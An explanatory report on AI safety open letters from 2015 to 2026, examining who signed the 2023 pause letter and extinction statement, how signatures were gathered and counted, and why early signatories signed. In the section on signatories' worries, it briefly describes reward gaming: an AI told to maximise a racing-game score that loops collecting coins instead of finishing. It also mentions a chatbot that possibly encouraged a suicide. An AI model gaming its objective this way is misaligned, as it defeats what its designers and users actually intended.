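# Who signs AI safety open letters, why they sign, and how their views compare with those of other AI researchers

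## What are AI safety open letters, and what does a signature mean?

An AI safety open letter is a short public text about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence that people other than its writers sign. Since 2015, AI researchers, company executives, politicians, religious leaders and actors have signed such letters. Most are addressed to governments or AI companies. The letters have no legal force, and any influence they have comes largely from who signs them.

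Organisers use letters to draw attention to a subject and often to press a particular demand. They also want to show that many people share a worry. A researcher who privately fears a catastrophe may keep quiet if she believes her colleagues would find the fear eccentric, and a list of respected names can change that belief. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, gave this as its purpose in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*. It wrote that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously. In game theory, common knowledge means a fact that everybody knows, and that everybody knows everybody else knows.

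Much of the argument concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The argument is also usually about future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind many of the letters, sets a higher bar in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where it describes AGI as AI "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". In a press release for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) defines superintelligence, an even more distant prospect, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

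### The letters from 2015 to 2026

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (2015) announced a letter on research priorities, signed by AI researchers from universities and industry. The signatories argued that AI was progressing fast enough to justify research on making it robust and beneficial as well as more capable. Two years later a conference organised by the institute produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of values for the development of AI. AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes the principle that development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The institute's list of its campaigns, *FLI Open Letters*, also includes a 2018 pledge that nobody should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. None of these texts asked developers to stop or slow their work on general-purpose AI.

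In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter, called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, a single sentence that named a priority but proposed no measure. The companies did not pause, and on 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a stronger demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute's summary says that a broad coalition demanded that AI serve humanity and not replace it. On 28 July 2026 employees of frontier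 AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose models, published Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Open letters are also used to defend AI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, recounts that four days before Pacing the Frontier, Microsoft and more than 200 other companies published a letter defending models that anyone can download, which they feared the government might restrict.

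### What the two letters of 2023 contain

The pause letter is about two pages long. It opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and that AI companies are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody can understand or reliably control. Four questions follow. Two concern harms that would not require a machine smarter than people: a flood of propaganda, and the automation of all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The other two are whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of their civilisation. The letter argues that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. It also cites OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important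 to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of computing power. The letter says that this point "is now".

The pause itself comes with conditions. It should be public and verifiable, and it should cover all the key actors. If the companies cannot arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Companies and outside experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols, under independent audit, strict enough to make any system that follows them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also contains a long list of requests to developers and policymakers with no six-month limit on them:

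- new regulatory authorities for AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar methods to tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

The body of the letter does not use the word "extinction", although the question about replacement comes close to the idea. The letter gives no probability or date for a disaster. It states that it is not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and the Future of Life Institute added in its answers to questions that products already on the market could stay there. The letter does not say how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested the amount of computation in a training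 run as a reasonable proxy, and it conceded that the wider reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter does not say what should happen after six months if the protocols are not ready.

Signatories of the 22-word extinction statement declare that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) notes that the statement doesn't specify which risks its signatories have in mind, how severe they think those risks are, how anyone might reduce them, or who should be responsible. The statement doesn't call for a pause or a law, and it gives no probability of extinction. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can therefore sign as honestly as someone who puts it at one in two, provided both think the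 chance is worth serious effort.

Even the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is ambiguous. The statement uses the word "alongside", which could mean that the dangers are equally grave or merely that they belong on the same list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) uses the stronger reading in its headline, which describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the New York Times, reported a warning that the technology "might one day pose an existential threat to humanity". Coverage of this kind surprised at least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who does not think that AI threatens humanity with extinction. Within days of signing, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had taken the statement to mean that AI is a risk similar to pandemics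 and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over".

### How organisers gather names

Organisers begin to collect names before the public sees the text. Future of Life Institute staff wrote the pause letter after consulting AI experts, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories had no part in the drafting and, according to the institute, learned of the letter only when asked to sign. The text was under embargo until a set date, but somebody shared it on social media early, and people added false names before the institute had improved its checks.

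Once an open letter is published, anyone can usually sign it through a form on its website. Before publishing a name, the Future of Life Institute runs an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and has its staff review the name. It labels signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have announced their signature in public. For the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety confirmed names by email or personal contact. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign Pacing the Frontier, and they could ask the organisers to withhold their names. Checks like these can establish that a real person signed, but not how much that person knows about AI or how carefully they read the text.

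The two routes bring in different people. Early signatories, whose names were on a letter at or near publication, were often invited personally, so the early names depend on whom the organisers knew and thought worth asking. Later names depend on who heard of the letter and cared enough to find the form, which statisticians call self-selection. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the pause letter on 29 March, and by 5 May the list had passed 27,000, so nearly all of those names were added after the launch. A missing name is even harder to interpret, because the person may disagree, may agree but dislike the wording, may have an employer who would object, or may never have heard of the letter.

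### What a signature can express

People who sign an open letter accept a fixed text, with no way to show how strongly they agree. Organisers themselves say that a signature does not necessarily mean agreement with every line. The Future of Life Institute wrote on 31 March 2023 that not all signatories of the pause letter "agree with us a hundred percent", and "that's OK".

Some people sign because they agree on balance. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support for Pacing the Frontier "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". He opposes regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their advantage, and is wary of what governments might do with such powerful technology. But he also thinks governments need to understand what is coming. His remark is one of 70 public comments by signatories in a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on launch day (*Pacing the Frontier*,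 2026).

Other comments in the same copy support the demand but little beyond it. Jeremy Hadfield and Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic and Danny Sawyer of Google all signed the same three paragraphs, but their comments differ. Hadfield does not believe that AI is advancing at a dangerous pace yet, and wants the option of slowing down in case it does. Sawyer thinks that trying to pace development could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would at least be better than an improvised one. Edwards-Appell described the industry's effort to build machines smarter than people, which nobody yet knows how to control, as "insane and suicidal".

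People may also sign mainly to draw attention to an issue. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies and governments may need ways to coordinate. Someone with that aim has reason to sign an imperfect text, because the number of signatures matters more than the wording.

Drafters word letters so that people with different views can sign them. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that he kept the extinction statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. Fortune (2026) called Pacing the Frontier "notably careful and slightly vague in its language". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the vagueness. He says the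 drafters asked for preparation rather than action, avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the worst dangers, so people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. He sees a trade-off between how much a letter says and how many important people will sign it.

Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, dislikes this compromise. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he criticizes the phrase "emerging risks". He suspects that readers will think of today's misbehaving models, while a signatory may have in mind machines that push humanity aside. The usual caution about open letters is that a signature can make someone look more alarmed than they are, as Schneier's did. If Soares is right, a mild text can also make its signatories look calmer than they are.

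### From signatures to survey answers

Surveys can measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, which a signature on an open letter doesn't show. A survey's response rate is the share of invited people who answered it. If 150 of 1,000 invited researchers reply, the response rate is 15 percent, and the opinions of the other 850 remain unknown. An open letter usually has no response rate, because nobody can count the people who saw it and decided not to sign.

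Survey reports have to summarize many answers in one number, and the choice of number matters a great deal when the answers are far apart. Suppose that five researchers give the probability that AI will cause human extinction as 0, 1, 5, 10 and 80 percent. The median is the middle answer when they are listed in order, here 5 percent. The mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, here 96 divided by 5, or 19.2 percent. Four of the five answers are below the mean, because the 80 percent answer accounts for most of it. If that answer had been 20 percent, the mean would have dropped to 7.2 percent and the median would not have changed. The median would also still be 5 percent if the highest answer were 100, so a report that gives only the median can hide a small group of very worried researchers.

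## Who signed the pause letter and the extinction statement?

The pause letter has tens of thousands of signatures, from Turing Award winners to web developers. The extinction statement has several hundred, mostly from academics and people in the AI industry. Many researchers signed both, but the most famous signatories are largely different. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed only the pause letter, while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the extinction statement.

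### How many people signed the pause letter?

Published counts of the pause letter's signatures range from about 1,100 to more than 50,000, and much of the difference comes from when the counts were made. The Future of Life Institute dates the letter 22 March 2023, but it became public on 28 March. Fortune counted 1,100 signatures the next day, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 on 31 March. The total passed 27,000 on 5 May. In August 2026 the letter's page on the institute's website showed 31,810, so about 85 percent of those signatures came in the first six weeks. The same page showed 134,015 signatures for the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence.

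Timing doesn't explain all the differences between reported signature counts. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, which seems to date from the week of the launch, reported more than 30,000 signatures when Fortune and Reuters were reporting fewer than 2,000. On 31 March the Future of Life Institute wrote that "over 1800 CEOs and over 1500 professors" had signed. Unless most of those professors were also CEOs, these two groups alone far exceeded the Reuters total for the same day.

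The most likely reason is that many more people had filled in the form than appeared on the public list. According to Vice, the institute stopped adding names to the list while it checked them. Vice and the institute may also have updated their figures later, since the institute describes its answers to questions as a "live document".

The same distinction may explain why two other totals are higher than the 31,810 the institute now shows. MIT researchers who interviewed early signatories put the total at over 50,000, and WIRED put it at nearly 35,000. These figures may count all submitted forms, including hoaxes, duplicates and people who never confirmed their email address, which the institute tries to remove. The institute's figure is safer to cite because the institute says it checks every name it publishes.

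### False names and loose descriptions

In the pause letter's first days, before signatures were checked, impostors signed as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Altman's name would have mattered most, since his company made GPT-4 and the letter asked for a halt to training anything stronger. Vice reported that nobody from OpenAI had signed.

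The institute blamed the false names on the letter's early leak. It removed them and held back new ones until staff had reviewed them. On 31 March it said that its process had improved and all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine, which left the reliability of the other names uncertain. Its current rules cover the whole list, and people listed by mistake can write to have it corrected.

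*List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the early names, shows how untidy the data were. More than a dozen people appear twice in its first 837 entries, including Craig Peters, the chief executive of Getty Images, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. One signatory's description is identical to that of the retired US senator Timothy Wirth. Another signatory is listed as a PhD student in "Pugilism" at MIT. Some of the errors may be the blogger's own, and there are too few to change the general picture, but they would cause mistakes in any count of signatories done by computer.

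The institute's figure of "1800 CEOs" is also less impressive than it sounds, because signatories described themselves and a CEO may be their company's only employee. At least five of the first 500 entries give the title "CEO" without naming a company. The professors include astronomers, chemists and linguists as well as computer scientists. Many are distinguished, but a professor of astrophysics has no special knowledge of whether GPT-4's successors would be dangerous.

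Some signatories worked for companies building large AI systems. The early entries include three research scientists at DeepMind (Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar) and employees of Google, Microsoft and Meta. Krakovna also co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

### Who signed the extinction statement?

Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn* reported that the extinction statement had more than 300 signatories when it came out on 30 May 2023. More than 100 of them were professors of AI. By October 2024 the list on the Center for AI Safety's website had grown to roughly 690 names. Anyone can fill in the form on that page, but the small total suggests that the organisers publish only the names of people they consider notable. If so, comparing the 690 names with the pause letter's 31,810 doesn't show which text had more support.

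The Center for AI Safety divides the extinction statement's signatories into "AI Scientists" (about 310 in October 2024) and "Other Notable Figures" (about 377). The scientists include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were the two most cited computer scientists in the world when the statement launched, according to the center. They also include Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and several professors at Chinese universities. Among the other figures are the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons, and the musician Grimes.

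The two labels are a poor guide to who does AI research. The organisers list Altman as an "Other Notable Figure", but they list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also run AI companies, as "AI Scientists". They also list a director of marketing science at Meta as an "AI Scientist" and the head of AI research at Google Cloud as an "Other Notable Figure". The count of 310 AI scientists who signed therefore depends on the organisers' classification, which follows no stated rule.

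About 140 of the 690 signatories gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI as an affiliation. Most of them were researchers and engineers, although company leaders got most of the attention. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its press release that no leader of Meta had signed. Two Meta employees, the marketing director and a research scientist, were on the list by October 2024. They probably signed after the launch, because a copy of the Center's page from 31 May 2023 does not show either name in the part of the list where it later appears.

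### Who signed both, and who signed only one?

About 120 people in the first 837 entries of the pause letter also signed the extinction statement, making up about one in six of the names on its October 2024 list. The true overlap is probably larger, since those entries are less than 3 percent of the pause letter's final list, though they include most of its well-known names.

Bengio and Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute consulted on the pause letter's wording, signed both texts. So did the institute's leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), also signed both, as did the three DeepMind researchers. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, signed the pause letter and later proposed the idea of a one-sentence statement.

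Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the AI company Stability AI, signed both documents despite doubts about a pause. His name appeared near the top of the pause letter. Vice quotes a tweet in which he said that he did not think a six-month pause was "the best idea" or agree with everything in the letter, but that it had "some interesting things" in it. He signed the extinction statement two months later.

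Several people who signed only the extinction statement had explained why they did not sign the pause letter. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, recalls Altman's complaint that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarks that the 22-word extinction statement is hardly more nuanced, but that it doesn't call for a pause. Bill Gates had said in April 2023 that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. Hinton still worked for Google in March and was avoiding criticism of any company, but he had left by the time the extinction statement appeared.

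Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that with a longer statement "people might object to small details". That concern fits people like Mostaque, who signed the pause letter despite disliking parts of it. It fits Altman less well, because a halt to training would have been a major change for OpenAI.

People from outside the field also signed the extinction statement. Meyer asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben why he had signed when AI might draw attention away from climate change. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and still hoped people might deal with one of these challenges in time.

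Musk, Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the pause letter but are not on the October 2024 list of signatories to the extinction statement. That copy of the list ends with a "Show More" button, so it may be incomplete, but Meyer also noted that Musk and Wozniak were missing when the statement launched. Marcus had said the pause letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". A missing name does not show that the person thinks extinction is unlikely.

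Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Bengio signed both texts, and Hinton signed only the extinction statement. LeCun signed neither, although an impostor briefly added his name to the pause letter, and DW noted his absence from the extinction statement. Newspapers could accurately report in 2023 that "godfathers of AI" were warning of extinction, but the three people most often given that title disagreed with each other.

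### Why the names at the top are not a sample

Most readers see only the first few names on an open letter, and most news reports quote only those. Organisers choose which names go at the top, and they have good reason to pick people the public will recognise. Readers therefore can't generalise from those names to the other signatories, as they could from a random sample.

The early copy of the pause letter lists Bengio, Russell, Musk and Wozniak first. Five of the first 20 signatories give a connection with the Future of Life Institute. A long run of professors follows, then a mixture of academics, founders and chief executives. There are many software engineers from about entry 550 and many PhD students further down. The letter therefore appears to come from academics or from programmers, depending on whether one reads the first 200 entries or starts at entry 554. Even all 837 entries would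 be a bad sample of the 31,810 signatories, because most of the later ones found the letter themselves.

Judging the extinction statement by its top 50 names makes the share of signatories from major AI companies look nearly twice as large as it is. Of the 50 people named on a January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's page, 18 (36 percent) gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI as an affiliation. On the much longer list of October 2024, about 20 percent did.

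The people at the top of the list were not necessarily the first to sign. In October 2024 the congressman Ted Lieu and Bill Gates were seventh and eighth, but neither was near the top on the day after the launch. Igor Babuschkin was eleventh, listed as a co-founder of xAI, which Musk did not announce until July 2023. The organisers evidently move prominent latecomers up the list, update people's job titles, or both. The current page does not show who signed when, so a study of early signatories would need a copy of the list from the time.

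### How to count the signatories properly

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of either list by field, employer, country, gender and seniority. The organisers provide little more than the institute's totals for CEOs and professors and the Center for AI Safety's two labels for signatories. Statements such as "most signatories are academics" or "the signatories are mostly men" are therefore impressions, usually based on the names listed first.

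Mathematicians have demonstrated a better way to study who signs open letters. *Comparing demographics of signatories to public letters on diversity* (Topaz, Cart and colleagues, 2020) examined three letters from late 2019 about diversity statements, in which applicants for academic jobs describe what they would do for under-represented groups. Letter A supported the statements, Letter B asked for open debate, and Letter C opposed making the statements mandatory. The researchers removed duplicates, hoaxes such as "Donald J. Trump, University of Washington, D.C." and the six people who had signed both A and B, which left 1,425 signatories.

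The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look each person up. Four workers independently recorded the person's apparent gender and ethnicity, type of institution, job and academic field. The researchers accepted an answer if at least three of the four agreed. Otherwise they asked a fifth worker, and left the entry blank if there still weren't three matching answers. They then checked 72 randomly chosen records by hand and found no mistakes in gender, institution or field, one doubtful case in ethnicity and four mistakes in job title.

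Women made up about 51 percent of the people who signed only Letter A, 16 percent of those who signed only Letter B, and under 10 percent of those who signed both B and C. Among signatories in higher education, about 45 percent of the Letter A group currently or previously held a permanent academic post (tenure), compared with 99 percent of those who signed only Letter C.

Women hold about 20 percent of tenured and tenure-track posts in US mathematics departments that award doctorates. Among signatories in roughly comparable posts, women were 47 percent of the Letter A group and 10 percent of the Letter B group, so neither group was typical of the profession. The researchers acknowledged a stake in the result, because six of the ten had helped to draft Letter A and had signed it. Outsiders did most of the coding and the data are public, which limits the risk of bias.

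The same method would work for the AI letters, with some changes. A research team could code all 690 or so names on the extinction statement. For the pause letter, drawing 1,000 names at random from the full list would take less work and give percentages accurate to within about three points. The team would first need to save dated copies of both lists, since people change jobs and organisers change the order. It would also have to match names by hand, because some people appear under different versions of their name. The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, for example, is "Jose H. Orallo" on one list and "Jose Hernandez-Orallo" on the other.

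The hardest decision would be whom to count as an AI researcher. The most useful rule would be one that surveys already use, such as having published at a leading machine-learning conference. The team could then compare signatories with everyone else who meets the rule, by country, seniority and employer, to see whether, for example, senior professors are more likely to sign than junior ones. Many of the pause letter's signatories gave only a job title, such as "Software Engineer", and some would be impossible to identify. The team would have to report how many it could not identify, because people who are easy to find online tend to be more prominent.

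A count of this kind would not explain why the groups differ. Topaz and colleagues could not tell whether the three letters they studied appealed to people with different values or had just circulated among different groups of friends and colleagues. Untenured mathematicians might also have agreed with Letter C but been afraid to sign it. Separating these explanations would require asking the signatories, and preferably some people who did not sign.

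## Why did early signatories of the pause letter sign?

The best evidence on why people signed the pause letter comes from Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who asked early signatories in the spring of 2023. Everyone they heard from thought companies were developing and releasing advanced AI too fast. But almost none expected a six-month pause, many were not really asking for one, and only a few were mainly worried about existential risk.

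### How Struckman and Kupiec gathered their evidence

The students sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to other early signatories at MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, a response rate of 26 percent. Twenty-one spoke with a student, and the rest answered in writing.

Most of the people quoted in the paper are academics, many of them computer scientists. They include the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto, Moshe Vardi of Rice University, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. The students also heard from a philosopher, a doctoral student, and Alessandro Perilli, who had recently left a job in automation at the software company Red Hat. MIT is probably over-represented because the students deliberately wrote to people there. Max Tegmark, who helped lead the campaign for the letter, is also an MIT professor.

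The students wrote two questionnaires. The longer one had ten open questions, such as "What made you decide to sign the open letter?", and ten statements to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered, among other things, whether a moratorium was necessary, whether one would happen, and whether the letter reflected the respondent's own thoughts. The shorter questionnaire kept the ten statements and replaced the open questions with one box for comments.

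An appendix presents the ratings in ten charts, but these are weak evidence even about early signatories. Even if all 37 contributors had filled in a form, one person's answer would shift a result by nearly three percentage points. Some of the statements are also hard to interpret. One is that AGI is likely "within a lifetime", but it doesn't define AGI or specify whose lifetime. Another is that unintentionally misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) is a greater concern than malicious use, and someone could agree with that while worrying very little about either. No question on either form mentions extinction.

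Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university class and released it in June 2023 without peer review. They let the interviewees read and approve how the paper represented them. This protects well against misquotation but does less to check the paper's general claims, because no interviewee could know what "most" of the others had said.

The paper quotes one person who never signed the letter, Yu-Ting Kuo, so his remarks are not evidence of why anyone signed. Kuo, who retired from Microsoft as a corporate vice-president in 2021, told the students that he regretted not foreseeing that governments might use facial recognition to harm citizens. He also talked about low pay for workers who label AI training data.

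Nearly all the dated contributions fall between 20 April and 8 May 2023. By then the letter was famous and no company had paused, so people were explaining their decision with some hindsight. Someone who had half hoped for a pause in March could easily say in May that he had never expected one. Several other signatories publicly explained their reasons at about the time they signed, and their accounts can serve as a check on the later ones.

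### What the signatories hoped to achieve

All the interviewees were motivated by a general wish for AI development to slow down. Struckman and Kupiec sorted the interviewees' other reasons for signing by the audience they hoped to reach: AI developers, regulators or the public.

Most early signatories blamed competition for the pace of AI development and did not think badly of the people building the models. Many were technologists themselves. A company that spends an extra year testing a product may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each company hurries even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Struckman and Kupiec call this pressure "Moloch", a name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Some signatories hoped a public call to slow down would help cautious people inside the companies argue for a delay. Others doubted it would work, because they thought developers were too ambitious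 to want an excuse to slow down.

Yoshua Bengio also thought that some people in the companies would welcome being slowed down. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that the less cautious companies had gained a competitive advantage since the release of ChatGPT. He suspected that many people in the industry were hoping for regulation that would apply to everyone equally.

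Other interviewees signed mainly to get regulators to act sooner. They expected governments to react slowly to a new technology and hoped the letter would start the discussion earlier. Some doubted that regulators were capable of regulating AI, and others were cautiously optimistic about governments' recent efforts. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders, including people from industry, said AI was "too important to leave it to the free market".

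The third audience was the public. The letter's famous names were part of the appeal for the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who told the students he knew it could have a public impact "given the main signatories". Chuck Anderson, who works on machine learning at Colorado State University, complained that poorly reviewed publications and the popular press had misled people about what AI can do. Winfield told his university, UWE Bristol, in the interview *Professor of Robot Ethics Alan Winfield shares his views on AI advancements* that he had signed because people should be "calling out the dangers".

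Joe Kwon and James Koppel wanted to draw public attention to different dangers of AI. Kwon worked on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, a problem that affects systems already in use. He said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed. Koppel, who trains software engineers, mainly feared existential risk and would do a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously". He saw the letter as an attempt to get as many people as possible to agree on "some common ground".

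That strategy works only if people will sign a letter despite disliking parts of it, and some would not. Murray (2023) interviewed computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, within about two weeks of the letter's release. Padhraic Smyth had signed because researchers lack the tools to find out what their models can do. His colleague Sameer Singh also thought that people were adopting the models faster than anyone could understand them, and feared "catastrophic consequences". But Singh did not sign, mainly because he thought the letter paid too little attention to concrete dangers and workable plans. The two men had similar worries, so their decisions seem to have depended more on their opinions of the letter than on how dangerous they thought AI was.

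### Almost nobody expected a pause

Very few of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents thought that the companies would stop training larger models. Some of that may be hindsight, but other signatories had expressed the same doubts earlier. Pierre Baldi, another Irvine computer scientist, signed on the first day. He told Murray in early spring that he doubted anyone could implement a real pause worldwide, but that the letter was still useful "for raising awareness". Bengio called the hope that the technology giants would slow down "slim" but still thought it was worth starting a discussion that included all of society.

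Tegmark also said he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" when Albergotti (2023) interviewed him that September for *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He said his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many had been anxious about AI but afraid that others would call them "Luddite scaremongers" if they said so. He counted the Senate hearings and the public debate that followed as a success.

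Tegmark was speaking six months later, when it suited him to judge the letter by the attention it had received, but his account agrees with what Baldi and Bengio said in the first weeks. It also means that the people behind the letter and many of its signatories both saw it as a dramatic demand that would get people talking. Readers who took it as a practical plan could not have known this from the text, which asks for the pause "immediately".

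Perilli may be the clearest case of someone who signed without supporting the letter's main demand, that OpenAI and its competitors stop. He told the students that he did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing". He wanted outsiders to be able to examine the data and methods used to train new models. The letter also asked for auditing and oversight, so he had a reason to sign.

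### What worried the signatories

Struckman and Kupiec rarely give the number of people who shared each worry. They instead use words such as "several" and "many", which the table below lists.

| Worry | How common the students found it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody understands how the models work | the root of "nearly every" interviewee's fears | Camilo Rojas, Barry Bentley |
| Companies release products carelessly | "almost all" | Winfield, Barto |
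| Loss of jobs | "most" | Perilli, Benjamin Rosman |
| Criminal or military misuse | "many" | Vardi, Phillip Isola |
| Concentration of power and wealth | "many" | Peter Reiner, Winfield |
| Misinformation and manipulation | "multiple" | Barto, Vardi |
| Exploited workers and cultural influence | "multiple" | Winfield, Perilli |
| Emotional attachment to chatbots | "several" | Rojas, Baeza-Yates |
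| Loss of trust in information | "several" | Benjamin Kuipers, John Edwards |
| Existential risk | "a few" | Koppel |
| Environmental damage | "very few" | Winfield, Arvind Tiwary |

The order of the table is approximate, because "multiple" could mean more people than "several" or fewer, and the students do not appear to have asked everyone about every item. Their wording also varies between publications. In the full paper they write that "most" interviewees mentioned the loss of jobs, but in a shorter article they describe the experts as "universally concerned" about it. The number of people who raised a topic also shows little about how much it mattered to any of them. Environmental damage comes last in the table, but the carbon cost of very large models was one of only two main worries that Winfield listed for UWE Bristol.

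The most common worry was that developers did not understand their own systems. Developers can see a model's inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Stuart Russell had asked Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author of a study of GPT-4, whether the model had developed its own internal goals, and Bubeck had answered, "We have no idea."

This ignorance makes the alignment problem harder to solve. A system pursues the goal its designers gave it, which may differ slightly from the one they intended. Struckman and Kupiec use the example of an AI told to get the highest score in a racing game. It may drive in circles collecting coins that keep reappearing, and never finish the race. Barto explained that designers do not know beforehand how a system will achieve the objective they set. A system that makes medical or financial decisions could do real damage in the same way.

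Many interviewees concluded that companies should not sell products they don't understand. Winfield called the industry's habits "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway company whose motto was "move fast and break things". Barto said that a civil engineer with a new idea for a bridge would not simply build it and let the public try it out. The heise online article *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments* reports that he used the bridge comparison again in March 2025, when he and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, and said that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was "not good engineering practice".

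Some signatories worried about misinformation, because language models produce convincing falsehoods by accident and propagandists can use them to produce falsehoods on purpose. Barto was concerned about propagandists. Perilli worried about a less deliberate effect, that a model with a political leaning could gradually influence people who rely on its recommendations. Vardi pointed out that even before chatbots, algorithms chose what people saw in order to "maximize profit", and he blamed them for a society in which people "see different realities".

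Several interviewees feared that people would stop believing anything. Barto said that readers trust a respectable journalist partly because journalists retract their mistakes, and he did not see how a chatbot could do the same. John Edwards, a retired professor at Aston Business School, imagined a time when nobody could believe anything unless it was said face to face. Others worried that people would trust chatbots too much. Rojas, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, objected to products that presented ChatGPT as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches. Baeza-Yates mentioned a man in Belgium who had killed himself, possibly after encouragement from a chatbot.

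Most examples of criminal misuse were ordinary crimes that AI would make easier. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails. Rosman, a South African computer scientist, described fraudsters who copy a person's voice from a short recording and then tell the family they have kidnapped that person. But he also mentioned a study in which researchers had used language models to help synthesise ibuprofen, and feared that others could use the same method to make poisons that kill large numbers of people. Isola, who teaches at MIT, was most worried about weapons, since each country would want the most powerful AI for its armed forces. He had always supported open-source software, and said it made him "deeply uncomfortable" to consider whether developers should give these models away.

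The interviewees agreed that large changes to jobs were coming but disagreed about how bad they would be. Reiner, a neuroethicist, expected the largest transformation of work in history, with some jobs disappearing and many new kinds appearing. Rosman doubted that people could retrain fast enough, and feared that a large group of unemployed people with no stake in society could turn to violence. Perilli said he felt for the first time that technology threatened his own work. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, felt "vaguely threatened" because he writes and does mathematics. He did not think AI was anywhere near human cognition, but said that in many jobs it only needed to be good enough.

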